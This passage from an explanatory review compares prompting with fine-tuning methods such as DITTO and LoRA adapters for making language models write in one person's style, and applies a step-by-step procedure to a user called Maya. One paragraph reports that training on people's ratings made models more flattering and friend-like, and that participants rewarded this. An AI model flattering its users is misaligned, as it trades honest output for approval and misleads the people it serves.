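| Description in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on human preferences in general. Personalisation added only about 1.5 points to the average rating, and its advantage in the rankings was not significant.

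Prompting's poor result is weak evidence about Maya's options. The descriptions contained no examples of the person's writing, and demographics are a weak guide to anyone's taste. Prompts with demographics alone averaged a rating of 52, compared with 59 when they included a preference summary. The prompted models also wrote the shortest first replies, averaging 262 characters compared with 355 for the trained models. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57, and after adjusting for length, prompting no longer ranked significantly lower. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimise their prompts and that prompting would probably do better with leading models.

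Training on ratings also made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both. A system that learned from Maya's quick choices between drafts might change in the same way. Learning from her own emails wouldn't encourage flattery unless she already wrote that way.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the methods but predicted a person's favourite from the real conversations only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings matched their top choice 69% of the time. A benchmark with an AI judge can therefore identify the best method on average and still be a poor way to choose one for a particular person.

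### Why the results disagree

Most of these studies used different tasks and amounts of data, so some of their results only seem to conflict. The table covers the comparisons that used the same model, or related models, for both prompting and training.

| What the model wrote | Data per person | The person's own writing? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emails and blog posts | 7 texts | Yes | DITTO ahead of prompting; fine-tuning unclear |
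| News articles | 7 texts | Yes, professional | DITTO and fine-tuning ahead |
| Titles, headlines and tweets | 5 texts in the prompt, up to 50 for training | Yes, but very short | Fine-tuning ahead |
| Answers to reasoning problems | 30 examples per task | No | Prompting slightly ahead; both together best |
| Answers to reasoning problems | About 150 examples per task | No | Fine-tuning ahead; both together best |
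| Interview answers | 100 in the prompt, about 1,375 for training | No, speech | Mixed |
| Chat replies | About 46 ratings | No | Training ahead of written descriptions |

The strength of the prompted model has changed the result at least once, when Claude 3 Sonnet replaced GPT-4 in the comparison with DITTO. Results from training small models probably understate what the same training could do for a stronger model. Nobody seems to have given a leading 2026 model and a trained model the same few texts and asked the people who wrote those texts to choose between the outputs.

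*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* is the closest recent test, with eight examples per person. Which method did better depended on the adapter size. Both methods also benefited from other people's data. The prompted model had already been trained on examples from many users, and each personal adapter started from one trained on everyone's data. Maya wouldn't have either advantage with an ordinary model.

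Genre matters because some genres follow conventions that the model doesn't use by default. Seven news articles by one reporter probably teach a model a lot about news writing as well as about the reporter, which may be why fine-tuning did much better on news than on student emails. Subject matter can also widen the gap between genres, as it did in Wang and colleagues' tests of prompting.

Results can also depend on who judges the texts. In the prompting experiments of Chakrabarty and colleagues, only the expert readers preferred human imitations of an author's style. The 516 college-educated general readers had no significant preference on style and preferred the models' writing for quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar split between experts and general readers. Maya is the expert on her own emails, so she may notice a difference that a language model or a stranger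 would miss.

Weak baselines account for some of the remaining disagreement. Shaikh and colleagues tuned DITTO's settings but tried only a few variations of the prompt. Patel and colleagues later found that adding one request to study the examples before writing gave most of the style gain of their full method. *ProTTT* (2026) reports that adding written information about a user to the prompt doesn't always help. Prompting methods vary widely, so a poor result for one doesn't rule out the others.

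### Choosing a method

The following procedure starts with the methods that are easiest to try and reverse.

1. Decide whether the texts can go to an outside company. If they can, use the strongest model available. If they have to stay on the person's own computer, use a local model and consider training it sooner.
2. With fewer than about ten texts, put them all in the prompt along with their tasks and recipients. Ask the model to work out the style before it writes.
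3. Add a short description if the person wants to read or correct what the model has inferred. Keep the examples in the prompt as well.
4. Have the person compare drafts without knowing which method produced them. Stop if the drafts need little editing.
5. If they still need a lot of editing and the model's weights are available, try training. With about seven texts, DITTO has better support than fine-tuning alone. With 30 or more, try fine-tuning with examples in the prompt. Compare the results with those from step 3 before adopting either.
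6. Consider running costs if there are many users or long examples. A description is cheap to store and process. An adapter shortens each prompt but has to be trained and stored.

The table applies these steps to Maya.

| Step | What Maya does | Evidence or judgement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Removes private details and uses a current commercial model | Evidence that stronger models use examples better; judgement about privacy |
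| 2 | Supplies all four emails and notes how well she knows each recipient | Evidence that examples help; judgement that the notes will help with jokes |
| 3 | Has the model draft a description, then changes "under 50 words" to "under 80" and adds when to joke | Evidence from 16 people that a description and examples work better than examples alone; judgement that she will spot the errors |
| 4 | Hides each email in turn and compares a draft based on the other three with one based on none | Judgement; four wins out of four would happen by chance 6% of the time |
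| 5 | Doesn't train a model unless the drafts remain poor | Mostly judgement |
| 6 | Ignores the cost of processing 170 extra words | Arithmetic |

Step 5 is the most debatable. DITTO beat prompting in the only test that closely matches Maya's case, in which real people each supplied four emails and judged the results. Prompting takes minutes to try, but putting it first assumes that a 2026 model would do much better than GPT-4 did in that study. Cho and colleagues' results make this plausible, though only a new test with people could confirm it.

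Training makes more sense if Maya has to keep her emails on her own computer. She would then be choosing between methods for the same small model, and DITTO's win rate on emails and blog posts was 25 points higher than prompted Mistral's. She would still need suitable hardware, since Shaikh and colleagues trained their models on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

A company with many users also has to consider storage. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) reports that one existing method stores 16.78 MB per user, or almost 17 terabytes for a million people. The paper's own method shares most of what it learns between users and keeps only a small code for each person. It also did better than the other methods tested when users had little history. However, users can't read or edit a code as they can a description. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study were more comfortable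 with personalisation based on their stated preferences or ratings than with methods that inferred preferences without asking. A company could therefore use a shared model to write the drafts and still give each user a short list of rules to correct.
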